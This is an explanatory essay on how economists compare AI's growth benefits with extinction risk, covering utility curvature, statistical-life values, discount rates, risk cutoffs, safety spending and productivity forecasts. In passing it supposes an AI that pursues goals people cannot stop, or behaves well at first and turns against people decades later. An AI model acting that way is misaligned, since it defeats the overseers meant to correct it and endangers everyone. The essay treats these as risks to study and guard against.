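# How economists weigh the growth benefits of advanced AI against its catastrophic risks

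## How can growth and human survival be weighed on one scale?

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly asked how it will affect output, wages and jobs. A few also ask how much existential risk from advanced AI is worth accepting, given that it could make people much richer. Existential risk is the chance that an event kills all humans or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

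Charles Jones suggests in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that the kind of AI that would raise living standards enormously also seems the most likely to threaten everyone. An AI that only drafts emails will do little for growth and poses no threat to human survival. An AI that can do a leading biochemist's work, in as many copies as a data centre can run, might cure cancer. It might also help a terrorist group design a virus worse than smallpox, or pursue goals of its own that people cannot stop. So anyone who expects huge gains has some reason to expect serious danger too. This is Jones's judgement about a technology that does not exist yet, and he hedges it: "Maybe those two things go together," he says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024).

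The risks may arrive before the gains, though. In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links will delay the gains. Weak links are essential tasks that stay slow and so limit the benefit of speeding up other tasks. Even before those tasks speed up, an AI that is superhuman only at software could help a criminal hack a virology lab.

Economists compare growth and survival by converting both into wellbeing and weighting each outcome by its probability. They don't use money alone because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and it has no value to someone who has died. The conversion takes several steps, and people can disagree about each of them.

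### What a growth rate adds up to

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In a chart from Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which starts in 1870, even the Great Depression and the wartime rebound look like small deviations from a 2% line. Each year's growth builds on the last, so at 2% a year income doubles in about 35 years. Dividing 70 by the growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. Jones estimates that income per person has risen roughly 18-fold since 1870.

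At 10% a year, the rate he uses for a very successful AI, income doubles in about seven years. Over 40 years, 2% growth slightly more than doubles income, while 10% growth multiplies it by around 50, which is about the gap between the poorest countries and the United States today. Even an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would leave people about a fifth richer after 40 years than they would otherwise have been.

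Forecasts of AI's effect often use a narrower measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP grows when an economy produces more from the same labour and capital. To calculate this growth, economists take the growth of output and subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%, and workers receive two-thirds of income. Labour then accounts for 0.67 points of the growth and capital for 1 point, leaving 1.33 points of TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this kind of accounting in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to study how much of past American growth came from automation.

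TFP figures are easy to misread. Output can grow even when TFP doesn't, as in a boom in data-centre construction. Forecasters also often report TFP gains as a total for a decade, so a 5% gain may mean only about half a percent a year.

### Why extra consumption counts for less and less

A utility function is a formula that turns a person's consumption into a measure of wellbeing. Nearly every economist assumes the function is curved, so that a second car adds less wellbeing than the first. Its curvature, called gamma, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

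When gamma is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When gamma is 2, wellbeing equals a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption. If today's average consumption is set at 1, doubling it adds 0.5, because 1/c falls from 1 to 0.5. Each further doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Consumption rises | Added wellbeing, gamma = 1 | Added wellbeing, gamma = 2 |
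|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| from 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| from 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 0.125 |
| from 8 to 16 | 0.69 | 0.0625 |
| from 1 to infinity | unlimited | 1 |

The bottom row matters most. With gamma at 2, consumption beyond today's level can never add more than 1 to utility, however much AI produces. With log utility there is no ceiling, so a big enough gain in consumption can outweigh almost any risk. The two formulas hardly differ over an ordinary pay rise, but they differ greatly over fiftyfold gains, which nobody has observed people choosing or refusing. Jones favours a gamma above 1, partly because a large literature in economics does and partly because he finds the implications of log utility unappealing. These are reasonable grounds for a default, but neither measures how people value gains that large.

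Longer lives escape the ceiling, since they add years of wellbeing instead of comforts within a year.

### Pricing survival from small risks

The table shows how much wellbeing greater wealth adds, but not how much a person loses by dying. To measure that loss, economists borrow the value of a statistical life from safety regulation. Governments use this figure to price small changes in the risk of death, and in the United States it is about $10 million per life.

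The Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The agency stresses that the $10 million is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

Researchers estimate how much people value small reductions in their risk of death by asking them directly, or by observing what they pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that these risks are often around 1 in 10,000 and that American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life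 in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps current, puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes have risen.

Jones converts the value of a life into the value of a year of life. If a 40-year-old has 40 years left and their life is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The ratio is still close to six with the department's 2023 value of $13.2 million, again spread over 40 years, and that year's consumption of about $56,000 per person.

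Now both sides sit on one scale. Count death as zero. In the units of the table, a year of life at today's consumption scores 6. Take a made-up gamble in which AI either makes everyone 16 times richer, at once and for good, or kills everyone. Under log utility the richer life scores 6 plus four doublings at 0.69 each, or about 8.8. The gamble beats standing still as long as the chance of extinction is below about 32%. With gamma at 2, the richer life scores only 6.94 and the limit drops to 13.5%. Infinite consumption would raise the score to 7 and the limit to about 14%. Such a limit is a risk cutoff, the highest one-time chance of extinction at which a model still recommends using AI. (Jones's full models also count the growth people would get without AI, which pushes the cutoff for gamma = 2 lower still.)

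Some critics reject the wage evidence behind the 6. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, supports the economist Peter Dorman's view that studies have not shown workers earning more for facing greater danger. Readers replied with newer studies that do find a premium. Dorman answered that one of them, on Alaskan fishing, fails to separate the danger of bad weather from its unpleasantness. Trudy Ann Cameron (2010), in *Euthanizing the Value of a Statistical Life*, objects that a single number is misleading, especially if the amount people will pay for each unit of safety varies with the size of the risk.

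Cameron's point matters a great deal for AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins by multiplying $10 million by a 1% risk to get $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. But the $10 million figure comes from risks of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller, and people cannot keep paying in proportion as the risk grows because they would run out of money. Jones's models partly account for this by assuming that each additional dollar given up reduces well-being more than the last, but they still take their starting value from the small risks.

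The value of a statistical life prices one person's death in a society that survives, which makes it hard to apply to extinction. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, objects that Jones has to treat the loss of everyone as the sum of individual losses. She checks that assumption against US spending on asteroid deflection. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that implies spending about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the benchmark she takes from Jones.

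Low spending on asteroid defence may mean that people mind extinction less than the sum of the deaths. Chevalier also suggests that voters struggle to judge tiny probabilities, and that a country that deflects an asteroid protects others that pay nothing. These last two explanations seem more likely, since she also cites a poll in which only 9% of American adults opposed asteroid defence by NASA. The low spending is therefore better evidence of how governments behave than of what survival is worth.

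Others think the sum is too small. Jones concedes that many people would find a 10% chance that everyone dies worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, even though each person's risk is the same, and that this instinct would justify more caution than his models do. Martin and Pindyck (2019) had already added up deaths this way in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, using the value of a statistical life to estimate that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of annual consumption. For extinction, the method seems most defensible as a way to value the lives of people now alive, leaving open the value of anything else that would be lost.

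### Later years and other people

Extinction also eliminates every year that would have followed, so the answer depends on how much those years count. The discount rate is the percentage by which the value of future wellbeing falls with each year of delay. At 1% a year, wellbeing a century from now counts for 37% of the same wellbeing today; at 3%, it counts for about 5%. An endless future of equally good years is therefore worth about 100 of today's years at 1%, and about 33 at 3%. At zero, it is worth infinitely many, so no finite gain could justify a permanent risk to it.

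Government discount rates are a poor guide to discounting future wellbeing. Shulman and Thornley report that the Environmental Protection Agency has used 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to try 3% and 7%. Agencies apply these rates to dollars, partly because money invested today earns a return. That reason does not apply directly to wellbeing. The reasons to discount wellbeing are impatience and the chance that the future wellbeing never occurs.

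Choosing a low discount rate still leaves open whether to count people not yet born. In his 2025 paper, Jones discounts by about 1% a year and, in the main case, gives future generations no weight. Shulman and Thornley defend a similar focus on living people for democratic governments. They argue that a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept this.

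To weigh growth against survival, economists imagine a "social planner" who decides for everyone, usually by choosing whatever gives the largest expected total of wellbeing. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it obscures differences between people and competition between countries. Poor people gain more from an extra thousand dollars than rich people do, so they might accept gambles that the rich would refuse. The founders of AI companies may tolerate far more risk than the average person, as Jones told SIEPR, and at present they largely make the choices. The planner also has no rivals, but a real country that slows AI development may see another speed up.

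### Where Jones, Acemoglu and Cowen differ

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, takes the possibility of explosive gains seriously and questions what they are worth. He uses models to work out how much risk such gains could justify and how much money people should spend on lowering it. He says the models are a way of thinking about the problem and cannot settle whether to shut AI down.

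Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to raise productivity far less in the near term than its promoters do. He also worries that companies are building it to replace workers, in which case many people could end up worse off even if average income rises.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, disputes the probabilities assigned to an AI catastrophe. He distrusts predictions of doom and thinks that, with the future this uncertain, people should go ahead with developing advanced AI.

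### The economists' letter of July 2026

Acemoglu and Cowen nonetheless signed the same open letter, which a group led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson published on July 13, 2026. It had more than 200 signatories at publication, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Two days later, it had nearly 2,000 (Axios, 2026).

In the four-sentence letter, the signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more, and far faster, than the Industrial Revolution did. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people. They do not propose a tax, a pause or a spending target.

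They do not mention extinction or catastrophe either. The only benefit they name is a major gain in living standards, and the only risk is large-scale job displacement, though the word "including" before it leaves room for worse risks. By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI researchers and public figures signed in 2023, is only about extinction and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

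Even this mild letter drew objections. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution mocked the idea of policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, refused to sign because he feared lending his name to whatever policies the organisers propose next. He traced the phrase about complementing humans to *Power and Progress*, a book by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Acemoglu himself reads the letter as a call to redirect AI away from replacing people. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* noted that he still doubts AI will advance as fast as its boosters claim, though recent breakthroughs have shaken him.

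## How much extinction risk would faster growth justify, and what is it worth paying to reduce it?

Charles Jones weighs growth against survival in *The A.I. Dilemma*. The paper came out as a working paper in 2023 and in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024. In one of its two models, a planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI, and in the other, the planner decides once whether to switch it on.

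### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

One more year of AI brings 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of losing life itself. The planner should stop when these balance, which happens when:

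value of a year of life, in years of consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

Here the right-hand side is 10 and the left-hand side is 6 in the United States today, so the AI is worth running at first. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so the left-hand side rises until it reaches 10.

How fast the value of a year of life rises with consumption depends on gamma, the curvature of the utility function. With log utility and today's consumption set at 1, a year of life is worth 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption must rise 55-fold before that value reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and at a risk of 1% a year, the planner accepts a 1-in-3 chance of extinction over that time.

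With gamma at 2, a year of life is worth 7 times consumption, minus 1. That value reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, so the planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With gamma at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% chance.

If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. The cutoff is a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

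Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", and expert estimates vary too widely to be much help in replacing them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates of the total risk from under 0.01% to over 95%. The model is more useful for working out how low the risk would have to be to justify running the AI. If expected growth is 10%, the yearly risk would have to be below 1.7%.

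Even that threshold applies only to the average American. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half as much would value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption and would tolerate a yearly risk of up to 4%.

### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

In this model, incomes grow only while the AI is running, which overstates the benefit of running it. Tom Houlden corrects this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper for non-economists. He assumes the economy grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, and he spreads the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the optimal running time falls from 37 years to 15. With a more sharply curved utility function, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

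The planner also can't wait for a safer AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and only then apply calculations like his. Houlden models a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, for an AI that delivers 30% growth. The pause is worthwhile only if utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%, because the faster growth starts later.

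He then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the risk shrinking by about 10% for each year of waiting. The result is a five-year pause in some versions, which brings the yearly risk down to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause in one. In August 2025 Houlden reported a mistake in this exercise. His code had returned pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones but were not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is worthwhile in cases where it was not with the original.

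The correction makes waiting look better than Houlden first thought. But he assumes, rather than shows, that a real pause would make AI safer, and he says a pause would need to come with investment in safety.

### Whether to switch it on at all

Jones's other model includes ordinary growth from the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time chance that everyone dies at the outset. The risk cutoff is the chance of extinction at which the two futures are equally good.

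For example, when gamma = 2, wellbeing can never exceed 7 a year, however rich people become. The planner discounts each future year by 2%, with 1% for impatience and 1% because people die, so a life at the ceiling from the first day would be worth 7 ÷ 0.02, or 350. Ordinary growth brings people towards the ceiling slowly and gives a total of 325, while AI growth gets them there sooner and gives about 342. Since 325 is 95.1% of 342, the planner will accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9%.

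Infinite consumption, starting immediately, would give the full 350. That would raise the cutoff only to 7.1%, because ordinary growth already gives 325 of the 350.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the ordinary mortality | Infinite consumption and half the ordinary mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
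| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

These cutoffs apply only if faster growth begins as soon as the AI is turned on, but Jones now expects weak links to delay it. If growth stayed at 2% for the first 20 years and then jumped to 10%, the 4.9% cutoff would fall to about 2.3%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The last two columns of the table describe an AI that also halves ordinary mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%. This raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. The ceiling on wellbeing doesn't limit the gains from extra years of life, so with gamma at 2 and 10% growth, the total rises from 342 to 458 and the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%.

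So for anyone who thinks gamma is 2 or more, the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits. AI would have to double lifespans, and safer alternatives would have to be unable to do the same. If ordinary medicine or a narrower, less dangerous AI could deliver half of those extra years, the planner would have much less reason to gamble. Jones assumes that AI halves mortality rates to see what would follow, and does not forecast that it will.

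The result also depends on treating extinction as a large number of individual deaths. In the model, a person who avoids cancer and a person who avoids an AI catastrophe gain the same thing, so the planner can trade one risk against the other. Growiec and Prettner doubt that societies should see it that way. When individuals die, others can have children and the population continues, but nothing offsets the death of everyone. They cite evolutionary research suggesting that it is advantageous to be more averse to a risk that strikes everybody together than to an equal risk that strikes people separately.

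If extinction is twice as bad as the sum of the individual losses, every cutoff in the table halves, and the 29% becomes 14.5%. That is still far above 4.9%, so longer lives would remain the strongest reason to accept risk. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad would accept a risk of at most about 3%.

### What patience does

A lower discount rate makes the planner more careful when AI brings only wealth, though not in every case. When Jones lowers the planner's total discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, with gamma at 2, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. A lower rate gives more weight to the long future that extinction would destroy, which would have been good even without AI's added wealth. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk.

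If AI also halves mortality, the effect reverses and the cutoff rises from 30.4% to 91.2%. In the model, a lower death rate reduces the discount rate because more people are alive to enjoy each future year. With AI, the discount rate falls to 0.05%, which makes the future very valuable.

The 91% comes from counting people who don't exist yet. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and his planner values everyone in it. A planner who counted only people now alive, and had no impatience, would accept a risk of at most about 52%. Jones gets a similar figure, 50%, from an example in which the number of births each year is constant and everyone lives twice as long.

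### A much stricter result

Growiec and Prettner reach far lower cutoffs from similar assumptions. In their main case, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. Their planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, compared with 45% under log utility.

The gap between 0.28% and Jones's cutoffs comes mainly from the value placed on a year of life, with curvature playing little part. Jones sets that value at six years of consumption, based on what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner start from a level of consumption at which life is no better than death, and their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With gamma at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If their planner used Jones's figure of six, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 16%. The 0.28% is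 therefore weak evidence that people should refuse all but the safest AI.

They do consider delayed dangers, which Jones leaves out. An AI might behave well at first and turn against people decades later, or its side effects might build up slowly. In their main case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took control. With log utility, 42 years would be enough. These results depend heavily on a 3% discount rate, which makes a year of wellbeing 42 years from now count for less than a third of one today.

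### What it is worth paying to lower the risk

In his 2025 work, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. In the calculations above, the planner has no option to spend money on reducing the danger.

He starts by valuing the avoidance of a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than the yearly GDP per person of about $85,000. He then compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He grants that few people think this response was ideal, so it is little guide to how much a society should spend, though it does show how much one will tolerate losing.

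The published version, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the $100,000 calculation. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk makes sense in most of the scenarios he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations. The more detailed figures below come from his March 2025 draft.

The draft's baseline assumes that AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1%, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also sets gamma to 2 and assumes that people care only about their own lives. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that they should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

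He then runs the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The extinction risk varies from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that can be removed from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varies how well spending works and how long it takes for the danger to arrive. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP a year across the runs, but it is zero in 33.1% of them.

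Optimal spending is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% or making spending a fifth as effective is enough to bring the optimum to zero. The average rises to 18.4% if people also care about one future generation the size of today's population, and it is 20.7% if the risk can be as high as 10%. Jones chose these ranges for illustration, so the 33.1% is not the probability that safety spending would be wasted.

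The spending in the baseline also costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person at today's income, while lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The draft appears to use income per decade to set how effective spending is, but income per year to value a life.

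With consistent units, each dollar spent in the baseline buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If a 5% risk fell within the decade, the best amount to spend under the corrected formula would be about 8% of GDP a year.

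The answer is just as sensitive to how much risk safety spending removes, which nobody has measured. In the baseline, the first 1% of a year's GDP, or about $290 billion in the United States, removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. It would pay for itself if it removed 1.6%, which seems achievable in a field that has had so little money. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. There is a strong case for spending much more than that, but not for spending 15.8% of GDP.

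Jones also points out that AI companies impose risks on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. He now works for Anthropic, which such a tax would affect. According to the author note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he has been a paid employee there since June 30, 2026, on leave from Stanford and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay. Both of his papers on existential risk came out before he started the job, but it is relevant to judging what he writes next.

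### How far willingness to pay can go

Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to remove the risk of extinction completely, assuming log utility, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up about a quarter of consumption to avoid even a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of extinction 50 years later.

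Giving up seven-eighths of consumption is much less drastic than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30% a year, people would be back at today's living standard in about seven years. In effect, the planner is willing to start the boom seven years late to be sure of surviving it. This result is also less sensitive than the 0.28% cutoff to the value placed on a year of life. With Jones's value, the planner would still give up about 80% of consumption.

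However, this is the maximum price for complete safety, which no one can provide. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment "colossal", but their model doesn't include how effective safety research is. It shows that success would be worth a great deal, but a government would also need to know what the research could achieve before setting a budget.

Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, brought the argument to a general audience in September 2026 with the essay "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?" Five days later, in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, he answered a question about whether safety rules would put at risk the huge sums invested in AI. He said people should get more comfortable with losing that money. He puts the investment at only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible benefits and harms of far more powerful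 AI might run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

He is right that investors' losses are a poor reason to accept a risk of extinction. But comparing the size of the numbers doesn't settle how much to slow down, because both sides run to quintillions and he attaches no probabilities to either. Jones's models suggest that the two sides are less evenly matched than the dollar figures imply. With gamma at 2, most of the extra consumption would add almost nothing to wellbeing, while the lives at stake would keep their full value.

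## How large will the gains be, and who will receive them?

Jones's cutoffs depend on how much AI adds to growth, and he usually assumes 10% a year. Daron Acemoglu's estimate works out to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

### Acemoglu's estimate

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about small improvements in an economy. Under the theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the task's share of the economy multiplied by the saving. If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 10% cheaper to provide, TFP rises by 0.1%. So to estimate AI's effect on TFP, Acemoglu needs only the share of tasks that AI will affect and the average saving on them.

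Acemoglu begins with research suggesting that AI could help with tasks that make up about 20% of the economy. Firms would find AI worth paying for in only some of those tasks. A study of computer vision (software that interprets images) found that automation would pay for itself in about 23% of the work it could do, and Acemoglu applies that share to AI in general. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

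For the saving, he averages experiments in which AI helped people write documents or answer customers' questions. These imply that AI cuts labour costs by about 27%. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14%. Then:

4.6% of the economy × 14.4% saving = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

If pay rose in line with TFP, someone earning $50,000 would be about $330 a year better off at the end of the decade.

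Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments used tasks that AI learns easily because it is clear what a good result looks like. Other tasks, such as working out why a patient's cough won't go away, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. He lowers the estimate to 0.53% to allow for these harder tasks. That is roughly the result if just over a quarter of the affected tasks are hard and AI saves a quarter as much on them as on the easy ones.

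Some new uses of AI may also do harm. A company that uses AI to manipulate its customers adds to GDP through its revenue but leaves the customers worse off. Acemoglu uses research on social media to calculate that such uses could raise GDP by 2% while lowering wellbeing by the equivalent of 0.72%. This calculation, which he leaves out of his main estimate, assumes that new AI products will resemble the worst parts of social media.

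### What the estimate leaves out

Cowen (2024), in a blog post also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, argues that the method is misleading whatever numbers go into it. Acemoglu's core model has only one good, so AI can make existing things cheaper but can't add new ones. A new product can be worth much more than a small saving on an old one. Cowen also expects AI to raise average productivity by driving the least productive firms out of business.

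Acemoglu leaves out new tasks partly because they are hard to measure, and partly because he thinks the industry is concentrating on automation and advertising. He leaves out faster science because he doubts that large advances will come within ten years. Cowen replies that if the gains arrive in years 10 to 15, a ten-year total is misleading.

Leaving out science could matter a great deal. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the light bulb raised productivity growth only while people were still adopting it. An invention that makes research more productive can keep raising growth for much longer.

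The estimate also assumes that AI gets no better than the models in those early experiments. If later models made it profitable to automate all the exposed tasks and doubled the saving on each, the same multiplication would give 20% × 29%, or 5.8% over ten years. That is almost nine times Acemoglu's figure, but still only about 0.6% a year.

Other estimates are similar. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year. Cowen calls 0.71 points a year plausible, which is ten times the rate implied by Acemoglu's 2024 draft, where 0.71% was the gain for the whole decade. So more than half a point a year seems easier to defend than 0.07. All of these figures are far below 10%, and Cowen grants that the optimists haven't shown that the gains will be large either.

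### What had shown up by 2026

Acemoglu wrote in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (July 2026) that AI's progress had yet to appear in the productivity statistics. He cited several studies that found no significant productivity gain at firms that had adopted AI, and he expected it to be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. He compared AI with speech recognition, where a program on sale in 1997 was already 95% accurate but consumers benefited little from the technology for another two decades.

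Many companies use AI, but most have yet to use it at scale. In a survey cited in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, most companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and only about a third had begun to scale it up.

*IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of the International Monetary Fund credited AI spending with supporting world growth, with Asian hardware makers gaining most. But such spending can raise output without raising total factor productivity (TFP).

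Official forecasters don't expect explosive growth. The vice-president of the European Central Bank said that rapid adoption of AI could add up to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro-area productivity growth over the next decade, as Business AM reported in *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026). This upper estimate is six times Acemoglu's figure.

The lack of large productivity gains so far is only weak evidence for Acemoglu's view that AI's gains will be small. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so someone who expects large gains from AI in the 2030s would also expect to see little in the 2026 statistics.

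### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti accept that AI may become extremely capable, and work out how much weak links, such as a shortage of electricians, would still hold the economy back. In their model, even unlimited software can't make up for such a shortage.

Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by:

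(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ)

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, no substitution is possible, and as σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

| σ | Gain from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinite output of half of all labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

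The gain for software is small in every row, but the gain in the right-hand column, which represents automating all cognitive work, depends almost entirely on σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for their main results, but we can't tell from past data how easily an economy would adapt if machines did all of its cognitive work.

The table also leaves out new ideas. In the full model, automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it with two speeds of machine improvement. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across American business since 1950, income per person in 2040 is only about 4% above its existing trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 and income is 3.2 times the trend. These figures come from a talk Jones gave in May 2026. In the March draft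 of the paper, income was 3% above trend in the slow case and growth was nearly 10% a year in the fast one, and Jones and Tonetti warned that the numbers might change.

The fast version has growth of 4.7% a year in 2020, rising to 7.3% by 2030, but actual growth is still around 2%. The fast version is better read as an illustration of what would happen if computer-like progress spread to everything than as a forecast for 2040.

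Critics think the weak links will stop limiting growth sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no "digital workers", whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them. *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, puts growth at 30% or more by 2040, because its author expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

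### Is double-digit growth likely?

The case for explosive growth depends on people being able to copy AI workers. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine is less useful than the last because there are too few people to work with them. If AI can do the people's work too, more output pays for more AI workers, who then produce still more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly speed up growth about tenfold. In simulations described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated just 30% of tasks.

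In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree that a standard textbook model can produce such growth. They also expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they consider economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline. They are responding to forecasts that include 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

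One suggestion is to ask how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich by then sounds like a lot, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

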